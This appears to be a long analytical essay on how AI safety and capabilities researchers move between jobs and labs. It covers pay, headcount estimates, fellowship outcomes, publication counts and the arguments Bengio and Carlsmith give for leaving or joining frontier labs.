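Here γ is the researcher's ability, β₀ is what a unit of ability is worth to an ordinary firm, and S is 1 if the firm takes a scientific approach and 0 if it doesn't. The firm's extra value from this approach is βₛ, φ is the share of it that the researcher gets by bargaining, and αₛ is how much the researcher values working that way. Scientific jobs pay less only when αₛ is larger than φβₛ. If the same holds for safety work, and a lab earns more because its safety team makes its models reliable enough to sell, the lab could pay that team very well, however devoted its members are.

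The general idea applies well to AI researchers, who can also weigh pay against the work itself, but the 20% figure does not. A 20% discount on the engineer's pay at Anthropic would be $172,500, and the engineer would give up nearly three times that by moving to METR. Stern measured baseline salaries, which hardly differ between METR and Anthropic, and the biologists were giving up pay for the freedom to do science. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might give up far more to help prevent it.

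It is also unclear why the biologists accepted lower pay. Williams points out that they may have done so because publications would help them get better jobs later. A researcher could likewise join METR partly to build a public record that a lab would eventually reward.

An average discount also hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industry jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get ahead wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and abler scientists wanted more than less able ones. The jobs were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when the money is real.

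If safety researchers vary as much, some would leave for a modest pay rise and others would refuse any offer. The most able researchers might be the hardest to tempt, but labs would also bid the most for them.

Stern's result can support doubts about the talent drain, because it shows that scientists accept lower pay for work they value. It doesn't support the claim that pay is irrelevant. The biologists in the study were weighing money against scientific freedom, and people making that choice may decide differently when the pay gap grows. A survey of AI researchers who had received both a safety offer and a capabilities offer would show the pay gap each person faced and which offer they took.

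### How competition can pull people towards safety

Critics would make a better argument by accepting that pay matters and returning to the idea that a commitment to safety helps a lab recruit. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that even engineers outside safety teams might avoid a company they thought reckless, for fear of sharing the blame if its AI caused harm.

An OpenAI investor went further in 2026, telling Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the talent war gave these researchers great leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, an auditing bill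 in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring about this change.

This is decent evidence that scarce researchers can influence what a lab does. It is weaker evidence about the talent drain, because OpenAI could support both bills without moving any people or computers to safety work. A spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and the political backlash against AI gave executives another reason to change course. The investor was also giving an opinion about what chief executives need to do, not reporting that a lab had expanded its safety team to stop people leaving.

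Anthropic is the obvious test of whether a safety reputation helps a lab keep its staff. In 2025 Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, arguing that equally skilled colleagues should earn the same. He said Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which "cannot be bought". Anthropic's retention rate was high at the time, which is consistent with his claim. But its shares were also rising in value and its models were improving, and either could have kept people there regardless of the mission.

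If the mission strongly attracted people, Anthropic should be able to hire them for less than its rivals pay, but there is little sign that it can. The Next Web reported that when Amodei's concern about recruits' motives became public in 2026, people online replied that Anthropic pays the most of any lab. Stern's model allows for a company that attracts idealists and still pays them well, so high pay doesn't show that the mission has no effect, but it does make that effect hard to separate from the effect of money.

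High pay can also help safety work later by making people rich enough to take a nonprofit job. Fore writes that under the rules for Anthropic's listing, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If the share price stayed constant, someone with $10 million in stock could raise $4.5 million before tax, enough to cover the engineer's yearly loss of $468,168 for more than nine years.

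If this effect is large, more Anthropic employees should start moving to nonprofits in 2027. They may not, because rich people often want more money, or at least more financial security. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often worry that their good fortune could end. Others may retire instead of doing safety work.

The founders' money may matter more than their employees' freedom to leave. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion. If 1% of that went to independent safety research, it would fund 1,000 researchers for a year, at the rough cost of $1 million each used earlier for LawZero. But the pledge doesn't commit the founders to funding safety research, and an evaluator that accepted the money would look less independent of Anthropic.

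### Amodei's worry about new recruits

Axios reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Amodei has become concerned that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. The company's interviews suggest that it takes the problem seriously. One applicant described to Axios an interview question about how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were getting it by 2025.

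If Amodei is right, the growth that made Anthropic's reputation for safety valuable is also attracting people who don't share Anthropic's concerns. That would weaken the argument that competition rewards conviction. It would matter less when counting safety workers, since someone who joins an interpretability team for the shares is still doing safety work. A lab could even use high pay to draw people from pretraining into safety.

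The effect of competition depends on the difference between what safety work and capabilities work pay the same person. If Anthropic applied Amodei's principle of equal pay for equal skill across all its teams, its safety researchers would have no financial reason to transfer to pretraining. A rival could still offer them more money to do capabilities work, and those who came for the money would presumably be the first to accept.

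### How far to trust stated reasons

Researchers seldom say publicly that they moved for money, and they have good reasons not to. An applicant who knows that Anthropic's interviewers ask about its stock falling to zero can work out which answer the company would prefer. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had said they would not be happy to see this happen, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so the question probably gets less informative each year.

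People leaving a lab have different incentives. They may want a reference or still have friends on the team, so John Schulman's warm words about OpenAI could partly reflect tact. Former employees who own shares also lose money if their criticism lowers the price, even if no contract forbids them to speak. Confidentiality may prevent someone who resigns over an alarming test result from describing it. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Someone who gives a vague explanation for leaving may therefore have a serious complaint, or may have had a better offer.

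Public statements, even true ones, usually concern the job a person is leaving, but the choice of the next job matters at least as much for the drain claim. Lilian Weng's illness is a good reason to have left Thinking Machines Lab, but it doesn't explain why she reportedly chose OpenAI over a university or a nonprofit.

Statements deserve more trust when they are awkward for the speaker. Sam Altman's claim that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers and Amodei's explanation of why his own staff stayed were both convenient for their companies. Amodei's reported worry about recruits is harder to dismiss as publicity, since it undermines the image Anthropic presents to applicants.

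The pay people give up to change jobs is better evidence of their conviction than what they say. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for METR, expecting Anthropic's shares to hold their value, shows that the move is worth at least $468,168 a year to them. Conviction might account for all of that, or some of it might be relief at leaving an exhausting job. The sum is also weaker evidence of conviction if the engineer has already sold $4.5 million of stock, because someone with that much money can give up a large salary without caring much about where they work.

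## Counting flows in both directions and safety's share of staff

An engineer who gives up half their pay to join METR shows conviction, but one engineer barely changes the totals. The claims about net flow and safety's share of staff concern everyone who works on capabilities or safety, including people who changed jobs without telling the press why.

### The arithmetic of a year

The number of safety staff can change in four ways. People switch in from capabilities work, others switch out to it, newcomers such as graduates take their first job in the field, and some people leave both kinds of work. So

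safety staff next year = safety staff this year + switches in − switches out + new entrants − people who leave the field.

A safety team's headcount doesn't show how many people moved between it and capabilities work. A team that grows from 100 to 120 may have gained 20 people from pretraining, or it may have hired 40 graduates and lost 20 people to pretraining. This example is only arithmetic, so it isn't evidence of which way people actually move.

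The table follows an invented industry through one year. "Other gains" are new entrants minus people who leave the field.

| | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff at the start** | 400 | 10,000 |
| **Switches in** | +40 | +20 |
| **Switches out** | −20 | −40 |
| **Other gains** | +64 | +3,520 |
| **Staff at the end** | 484 | 13,500 |
| **Growth** | 21% | 35% |

Two people switched into safety for each one who switched out. Yet safety's share of staff fell from 3.85% to 3.46%, because capabilities teams hired so many more outsiders. To keep its share, safety would have needed about 94 people to switch in instead of 40, or to gain 120 outsiders instead of 64.

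In the same year, 20 of the 400 safety researchers (5%) switched to capabilities, while 40 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers (0.4%) switched to safety. A safety researcher was therefore 12.5 times as likely to switch, which sounds worse for safety than either of the previous two statistics.

That matters to the manager of a safety team, who loses one person in 20 this way each year. It doesn't show that capabilities work is more attractive, because there are 25 capabilities jobs for every safety job. If everyone who changed jobs picked a new one at random, equal numbers would move in each direction, and a safety researcher would be 25 times as likely to switch fields as a capabilities researcher. Compared with random choice, researchers in the invented industry lean towards safety.

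### How fast the safety field has grown

The growth rates in the example are close to published estimates. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety research had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, up from about 300 in McAleese's 2022 estimate. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500 FTEs over the same period.

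For the 2025 figure, McAleese listed 67 active organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and made an intuitive guess at the number for each. An exponential curve fitted to the data from 2010 onwards rises by 21% a year.

That rate is probably too low. McAleese had only current team sizes, so the model uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started, because it has 30 in the list. This overstates the field's size in the early years and therefore understates its growth.

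Assuming that team sizes stay constant can greatly understate a field's growth. Suppose a field consists of one team of two people in 2015. By 2025 that team has 30 people, and a second team, founded in 2020, also has 30. The field has grown from 2 people to 60, or about 41% a year. If each team is assumed to have had 30 people since it was founded, the field appears to have grown from 30 to 60, or about 7% a year, because the founding of the second team is counted but hiring by existing teams is not.

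If team sizes were constant, McAleese's list gives about 390 FTEs in 2022, compared with the 300 estimated at the time. Growth from 390 to the 604 active FTEs in the 2025 list is 16% a year, whereas doubling from 300 to 600 is 26% a year. The assumption of constant team sizes doesn't explain the whole gap, because the newer list also includes organisations that the older one missed. The true growth rate for those three years is probably between the two.

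The bias is larger over longer periods. One commenter on the analysis, who was in the field in 2015, remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year. McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high. Growth from 50 to 604 in ten years averages 28% a year, and growth from 30 averages 35%. Some of that extra growth may come from a broader definition of safety, since the 2025 list includes work on jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safety training), which the commenter may not have counted.

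Another commenter estimated from a separate chart that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30 to 40% a year. If capabilities grows by 35% and safety by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher falls by about 10% a year. If the rates are 30% and 26%, it falls by only 3%. Capabilities may be growing more slowly than that. Nolan reports, from Zeki Data's figures, that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If capabilities has grown at that rate, safety could be roughly keeping pace.

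These estimates suggest that safety's share fell, but the fall is small relative to the guesswork in them. They also don show net flow. The 300 researchers safety gained between 2022 and 2025 could include many former capabilities researchers, or they could be 400 newcomers minus 100 people who switched out.

### Fifteen safety researchers at OpenAI, or two hundred

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the safety staff at AI labs. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson called the result a "rough estimate" and wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports roughly 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 staff at four labs, or about 3.4%. According to Mentat, neither the counting method nor the definition of a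 safety role is disclosed.

| Lab | McAleese, technical safety FTEs, 2025 | Olson, safety staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 15 | About 200 |
| **Anthropic** | 40 | About 170 with Google DeepMind |
| **Google DeepMind** | 30 | About 170 with Anthropic |
| **xAI** | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| **Total** | 85 | About 373 |

The figure of 170 is what remains of the total after subtracting OpenAI and xAI.

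Olson's figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's. The lab can't have hired that many safety researchers in the months between the two counts, so the difference must come mostly from definitions. McAleese included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from research agendas and publications. That count is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI in August 2024. Olson's tally may also include people who try to break models before release, enforce rules against misuse or write policy.

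Changing the definition reverses the ranking of the labs. McAleese counts more than twice as many safety researchers at Anthropic as at OpenAI, while Olson's count puts over half of the four labs' combined safety staff at OpenAI.

OpenAI probably has between 15 and 200 safety researchers. Fifteen seems too low because it leaves out many people who test models for dangerous abilities. McAleese conceded that the count could be too low for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that it misses staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Two hundred is too high if it includes people who police users' accounts, since that work is useful but isn't research.

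Safety's share of staff also depends on total headcount. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Olson's figure of 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of the March total and 2.5% of the planned one. To keep the share steady, OpenAI would have to add about 156 safety staff in nine months.

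Denain and Hutcheson found that many of OpenAI's openings are in sales and related work. Hiring a salesperson lowers safety's share of all staff without affecting the balance between safety and capabilities research. Safety's share of research staff is therefore the better measure for judging a drain of researchers, but neither Olson's tally nor McAleese's list provides it.

Three rough figures for OpenAI, taken together, are the best sign of a falling safety share at a single lab. Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 and McAleese's of 15 suggest that OpenAI's core group of safety researchers did not grow between August 2024 and late 2025. According to Zeki, OpenAI's research and engineering staff nearly doubles each year. If all three figures are right, the group's share of researchers roughly halved in a year. But Kokotajlo and McAleese did not count exactly the same group, and the counts are so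 small that an error of five people would change the result considerably.

### Where safety fellows go

Neither headcount shows where new safety researchers come from. Many enter the field through fellowships, short programmes that give people a mentor and a research project. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine such programmes, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which works on AI governance. Clay preliminarily found that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

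Eighty per cent of 647 is about 520 people, nearly half of the 1,100 McAleese counted in technical and non-technical safety work combined. This is probably partly because fellowships supply a very large part of the field and partly because McAleese's list misses many of the places where fellows end up. One commenter on McAleese's analysis noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that the current count might need to rise by 50 to 100%.

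A fellow who was previously a student counts as a new entrant to safety work, while one who spent the previous year on pretraining counts as a role switch. Clay's results don't separate the two. The profiles presumably list earlier jobs, so someone with access to the data could separate them, and this might be the easiest way to find some of the unpublicised switches into safety.

When asked how many fellows now worked on capabilities, Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs but not on explicit safety teams. Some of those may do policy or security work. If about 130 of the fellows no longer work in safety, fewer than a quarter of them went to a frontier lab. This is weak evidence that labs are not the main cause of losses from the field, at least among people early in their careers.

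Most of the 30 would not count as switches out of safety in any case. A fellowship of about three months is less than half of a year's work, so a student who does one and then joins a product team was never mainly a safety researcher. The field has lost a possible recruit, which affects the new-entrants term in the identity but not net flow.

The 80% figure is somewhat uncertain because Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and described the judgement as "eyeballing it". Several readers were surprised that it was so high, although MATS had reported a similar figure for its own alumni. The profiles also cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who moved to capabilities teams may have less reason to mention it.

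Counting alumni can exaggerate the number of entrants as well. In Clay's data, 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up each programme's published figures counts some of them twice.

### Safety's share of publications

Papers are easier to count than people, and the number of safety papers has grown sharply. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of accepted papers rose less steeply, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

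The study used a language model to sort papers by their titles and abstracts. Papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems counted as safety, but general work on reliability did not. A second reading removed papers in which safety was only a side issue. Silva and Oduro repeated this on a sample with a different model. The two models agreed on 98% of the initial decisions about which papers to keep as safety or ethics, but on only 85% of the decisions about whether that concern was central to a paper.

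Papers are a poor measure of jobs, which weakens the thirteenfold rise in safety's share of papers as evidence against a drain. A capabilities researcher can write one paper about jailbreaks and go back to other work. The growth is also concentrated in topics with commercial uses. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers, while only 28 papers in six years dealt with biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour or ways of controlling an untrustworthy model.

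The larger problem is that frontier labs publish little of their best capabilities work. Nolan cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. When a lab withholds capabilities papers but keeps publishing safety papers, safety's measured share rises even if nobody changes jobs. The new rules reportedly also made it harder to publish work that exposes weaknesses in Google's products, which may partly offset this effect.

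For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, the lab best known for safety.

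Readers of a cross-posted version of Finke's analysis noticed that it had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Finke accepted the point and had already suggested another explanation, that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more. The analysis is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic moved researchers away from safety. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind publishes much science unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look small.

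Following individual authors would come closer to measuring role switches. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) does this for five areas of AI research by comparing the mix of topics in each author's papers from one period to the next. Each author's score is zero if the mix stays the same and rises as the topics overlap less. Typical scores were between 0.25 and 0.30, so most authors stuck fairly closely to their subjects.

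Someone could apply the method to safety, but it would miss many of the moves that matter most here. A safety researcher who joins a pretraining team at a frontier lab will often stop publishing, and so will look the same in the data as one who retired.

### Why lists of named moves mislead

Journalists usually show who is winning the contest for researchers by listing people, but the contents of such a list depend heavily on how its compiler searches. Keenable, a service that generates reports automatically from web searches, produced several such lists in August 2026. One, *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* (2026), found 19 moves between January 2025 and 26 August 2026. Another, *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026), covered one more day and found 51.

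Even the longer list is tiny compared with the 20,900 researchers and engineers Zeki tracks. A random sample of 51 moves would still be useful, but this list isn't random, because reporters favour famous people and very large pay packages.

A public quarrel draws even more attention to a departure than the person's fame does. Jacob Coxon was little known, but his resignation post brought existential risk to the centre of public conversation, as Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift*. The post did not change the net flow of staff between capabilities and safety work.

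Lists of staff moves tend to miss people who leave without announcing a destination. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026) excludes departures with no confirmed next lab. A list like that would leave out Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Jonathan Uesato, three of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. It would also omit anyone who went to METR, which isn't a frontier lab. Contracts can also delay announcements. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind holds some researchers to clauses that bar them from joining a rival for six to 12 months, so a list for one year may miss people who resigned that year.

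The most serious omission is changes of role inside a company, because people can switch roles without any change of employer to report. John Schulman made most of his switch into safety before he left OpenAI. In the other direction, OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 as head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Information reported that his new assignment was AI reasoning. The move, which became known only because Mądry was prominent, appears to have been a switch out of safety, though work on reasoning can include some safety research.

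AlphaFold2 suggests how common internal moves can be. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind, Nolan reports. The Financial Times found that the lab had also reassigned most of the original authors in a single year, some of them to its Gemini models. None of this was safety work, but a lab could reorganise a safety team in the same way, and a list of resignations would not include those moves.

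These omissions don't have a predictable overall effect. Suppose reporters had covered half of the switches into safety in the invented industry and a tenth of the switches out. Their list would show 20 people going in and two coming out, a ratio of ten to one instead of the true two to one. If they had instead covered a tenth of the switches in and half of those out, the list would show four people going in and ten coming out, and readers would wrongly conclude that safety was losing people.

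### What it would take to measure net flow

No public dataset appears to measure net flow between safety and capabilities work. SignalFire and Zeki have published figures that track people's employers but not the kind of work they do.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest academic study of AI job moves. It used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, labelled each job as AI or non-AI by searching its title and description for AI-related terms, and traced people's moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The share of AI workers' moves that ended at the top tenth of hiring companies rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. A few large employers therefore increasingly determine what AI workers do, but this study also doesn't show how those employers divide them between safety and capabilities.

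Adapting the method would require at least three changes. Researchers would need a list of terms that identify safety jobs. They would have to label both the old job and the new one, because Li and colleagues classify a move only by the job a person leaves. They would also have to include transfers within a company, which the study leaves out.

Profile data can show when people change occupation. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) found that about 38.5% of people who switched jobs also changed job category, up from 35% in 2019. Revelio also supplied the records for Li and colleagues. But in these profiles, safety and capabilities researchers are much harder to tell apart than teachers and accountants, particularly when both kinds of researcher have the title "member of technical staff".

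Small labelling errors would greatly distort the ratio of switches into safety to switches out, because role switches are rare and capabilities staff are numerous. Suppose a dataset of the invented industry labelled 1% of people wrongly each year, at random. About 100 capabilities researchers would be labelled as safety staff in the first year and correctly in the second, so they would seem to have left safety. Another 100 or so would be labelled correctly in the first year and wrongly in the second, so they would seem to have joined it. Errors among the safety staff would add about four false switches each way. The data would show roughly 144 switches in and 124 out, so a real ratio of two to one would look like 1.2 to one.

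Labs could count these moves much better from their own records, since they know which team each person belongs to. A lab could publish how many researchers moved from capabilities teams to safety teams in a year and how many moved the other way, without naming anyone. To count moves between employers, it could ask new recruits what they mainly worked on in the previous year. Outsiders would still need to know how the lab defined a safety team, because two counts of OpenAI's safety staff can differ by a factor of 13.

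## What a departure changes at the old employer and the new one

The effect of a move is the difference between what gets done at both employers after it and what would have been done without it. The old employer usually hires a replacement, and the new one could usually have hired someone else, so even a perfect count of role switches would not measure how much work shifts from capabilities to safety.

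### A worked example of replacement

Suppose a capabilities researcher who produces 10 units of work a year leaves a frontier lab for a safety post elsewhere. The lab takes three months to find a replacement, who produces 9 units a year. In the first year the replacement works for nine months and produces 6.75 units, so capabilities work loses 3.25 units instead of 10. The safety organisation had another candidate, who would have produced 8 units a year. If the researcher produces 10 there, safety work gains 2 units a year.

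capabilities loss = leaver's old output − replacement's yearly output × fraction of the year worked

safety gain = leaver's new output − next-best candidate's output

From the second year on, capabilities work loses only 1 unit a year, while safety work still gains 2. Over three years, capabilities work loses 5.25 units and safety work gains 6. If we treated the researcher as a fixed amount of work, both totals would be 30.

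The result depends on how easily each employer could have found someone else. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Capabilities loss, first year | Safety gain, first year |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 3.25 | 2 |
| **Rare skill:** the lab needs nine months to find someone, who produces 5 units a year | 8.75 | 2 |
| **Unfilled post:** the safety job would have stayed empty all year | 3.25 | 10 |
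| **Retraining:** the researcher produces only 6 units in the first year of safety work | 3.25 | −2 |

A new hire also adds more when they start a new team, because without them the team might not exist. Jan Leike's arrival at Anthropic probably had some of this effect, although several of the researchers he came to lead already worked there and would have continued without him. The need for retraining reduces what a hire adds. A brilliant pretraining researcher can be a beginner at evaluating models, and for the first year or so an evaluation organization might have done better with a candidate experienced in that work.

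The effect on safety work also depends on what the rejected candidate does next and whom the lab hires as a replacement. If the rejected candidate takes another safety post that would have stayed empty, safety work gains a further 8 units. But if the lab fills its vacancy with a safety researcher who had been producing 9 units a year, and nobody takes over that person's old work, safety loses 6.75 units in the first year. After counting the gain from the original switch into safety, the net loss for the year is 4.75 units.

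OpenAI had a similar chain in 2024, in the opposite direction. When Leike resigned, the company gave his role to John Schulman, whose main work had been post-training, so a safety researcher's departure drew a capabilities researcher into safety work. Schulman left about three months later. OpenAI also dissolved the superalignment team and later the AGI Readiness team. When a lab closes a team, it loses everything the leavers would have produced and some of what the remaining members would have done together.

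### Where the expertise ends up

A safety researcher who changes labs can get more done and still leave the first lab worse off. Suppose someone produces 10 units of safety research a year at OpenAI and would produce 12 at Anthropic with more computing power. OpenAI's loss depends on how much of the research done at Anthropic it can use.

| Share of findings the other lab can use | Benefit to OpenAI, before and after | Benefit to Anthropic, before and after |
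|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 → 0 | 0 → 12 |
| **Half** | 10 → 6 | 5 → 12 |
| **90%** | 10 → 10.8 | 9 → 12 |

The combined benefit rises by 20% in every row, but OpenAI gains only if it can use more than about 83% of the findings. Below that share, OpenAI's loss could matter more than Anthropic's gain. If one careless lab could cause a catastrophe, extra safety research at a lab that already has plenty is a poor substitute for research at one that has little.

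In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) mapped the careers of about 60 prominent people across some 40 organisations. Safety-minded researchers tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while commercially minded ones stayed or came back. Fletcher and Khan think this concentrates safety research outside the largest lab, and that any insights from Anthropic or Thinking Machines Lab will have "limited direct effect on the OpenAI models".

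The claim about concentration fits McAleese's count of technical safety researchers but not Olson's broader count, which puts most of the labs' safety staff at OpenAI. OpenAI may have lost many of its specialists in controlling future systems while hiring plenty of people who test and police current ones.

Fletcher and Khan also sort people rather loosely. They count Thinking Machines Lab among the places where safety research has gone, yet they describe its founders mainly as the people who refined GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's flagship products. Three of those founders, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. Lilian Weng, who had the strongest safety background in the group, has reportedly gone back too, which is the reverse of the pattern they describe.

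The argument's weakest premise is that findings stay where researchers make them. Fletcher and Khan themselves call the movement of people between labs a mechanism of knowledge transfer. Jared Kaplan's work on scaling laws began at OpenAI and became the basis of Anthropic's strategy as well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed together, similarly spread to their competitors' products. OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper was public, so Leike could set up a team at Anthropic to continue the work without taking any secrets.

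These examples are somewhat unrepresentative, though, because scaling laws and human feedback both made models more useful, which gave every lab a commercial reason to adopt them. A competitor has no such reason to act on a finding that calls for a slower release or a less capable model, so OpenAI could read the paper and ignore it.

Some of what a safety researcher contributes can't be published in a paper. Someone has to test the model a lab is about to release, notice that a result looks wrong and argue for a delay. Fletcher and Khan trace many of OpenAI's departures to the crisis of November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive for five days. The people who then left were closely associated with caution about capabilities and commercial speed. Anthropic's publications could replace some of their research, but not the objections they would have raised in OpenAI's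 meetings. So the premise is mostly right about judgement and dissent, though it is mostly wrong about published methods.

### Bengio's case for leaving

In an October 2026 letter, Yoshua Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If only the safety researchers took his advice, this problem would get worse.

One argument for leaving is that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. Many people who stay agree, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, so it can't settle whether anyone should leave.

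Bengio's second premise is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The best reply is that safety work can make a model less dangerous without slowing the race. A safety researcher's resignation doesn't obviously slow it either. As Joe Benton noted before joining METR, many such researchers expect less conscientious people to replace them.

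Bengio does not expect governments to regulate the industry sufficiently in time, even though the companies are asking them to. He gives this as a reason to stop waiting, but it could equally be a reason to stay at a lab, since without regulation its staff may be the last people able to object before a dangerous release.

The last premise is that better places to work exist. Bengio gives the example of LawZero, which now has government money, and says that it and organisations like it are short of time and people. This is a good answer to researchers who think a frontier lab is their only option. But someone who studies how the largest models behave during training can't easily do that outside a frontier lab, and LawZero would first have to build comparable models.

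Bengio grants much of this. He writes that staff at the labs have vastly more information and resources than the public to bring about change, and he counts these among the "real reasons to continue". He says he isn't judging those who stay, but he asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards disaster.

Bengio also rejects the belief that each company must win because it alone will use the technology morally. In January, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that many lab leaders share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic think they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He is credible on this kind of reasoning because he says he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, although he is also recruiting and so has an interest in persuading people.

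The worked example suggests that his advice best suits capabilities researchers with rare skills, because their departure hurts a lab the most and LawZero needs people who can train models. The advice is also stronger if many people follow it at once, because a lab can replace one pretraining researcher with the next-best candidate but will soon run out of good candidates if it loses a third of the team in a month. Adding up the effects of single departures would therefore understate the effect of a mass resignation.

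Bengio's historical comparison shows how hard it is to organise a joint withdrawal from a race. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because, as he puts it, neither side would step out of the race first. A researcher who resigns alone does not take their employer out of the AI race.

Publicity might make up for this, but it is unreliable. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. The warning drew roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026), far fewer than Leike's or Jacob Coxon's posts. Sharma's departure, unlike Coxon's, also left a vacancy on a safety team.

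### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith held much the same view of the danger but made the opposite choice. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, where he led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the specification for how its model Claude should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision and discusses objections to it. His research on AI risk was already safety work, so he probably moved from one safety job to another.

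Carlsmith begins by arguing that a philosopher with his background is unusually well placed to work on the specification, which he thinks could affect many high-stakes decisions as models become more capable. In the worked example's terms, he expects the next-best candidate to be a good deal worse. He admits that most of the risk from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their specification, which even a perfect text wouldn't prevent. But he argues that a badly written specification could also cause a catastrophe, and that a specification's wording may affect how well training works.

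Carlsmith also argues that frontier companies can do some valuable things better than others can. They can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, publish alignment research, set an example for the industry and give evidence in favour of regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs its contribution to the race. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good even when that would cripple its business. In 2026, several months after he joined, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, which gives his caution some support.

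His third premise is that a person can do good at an institution that does harm overall. An employee normally strengthens whatever the institution is doing, but a particular job may work against it. This seems right for someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but it is much harder to apply to someone in pretraining, whose work is what critics of the company object to.

He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He would support a global halt until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should stop alone, because some competitors would continue anyway.

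Carlsmith also worries about safety talent concentrating at Anthropic. Too many like-minded people there could lead to groupthink, make the wider field reluctant to criticise the company and leave everyone exposed if it goes wrong. He also worries that some researchers would be more useful at nonprofits, in government or at other labs. He accepts that he is adding to the problem, but argues that this particular job is notably better for him at Anthropic. That may be true, but the field could still end up badly distributed if a hundred researchers each joined for a good personal reason.

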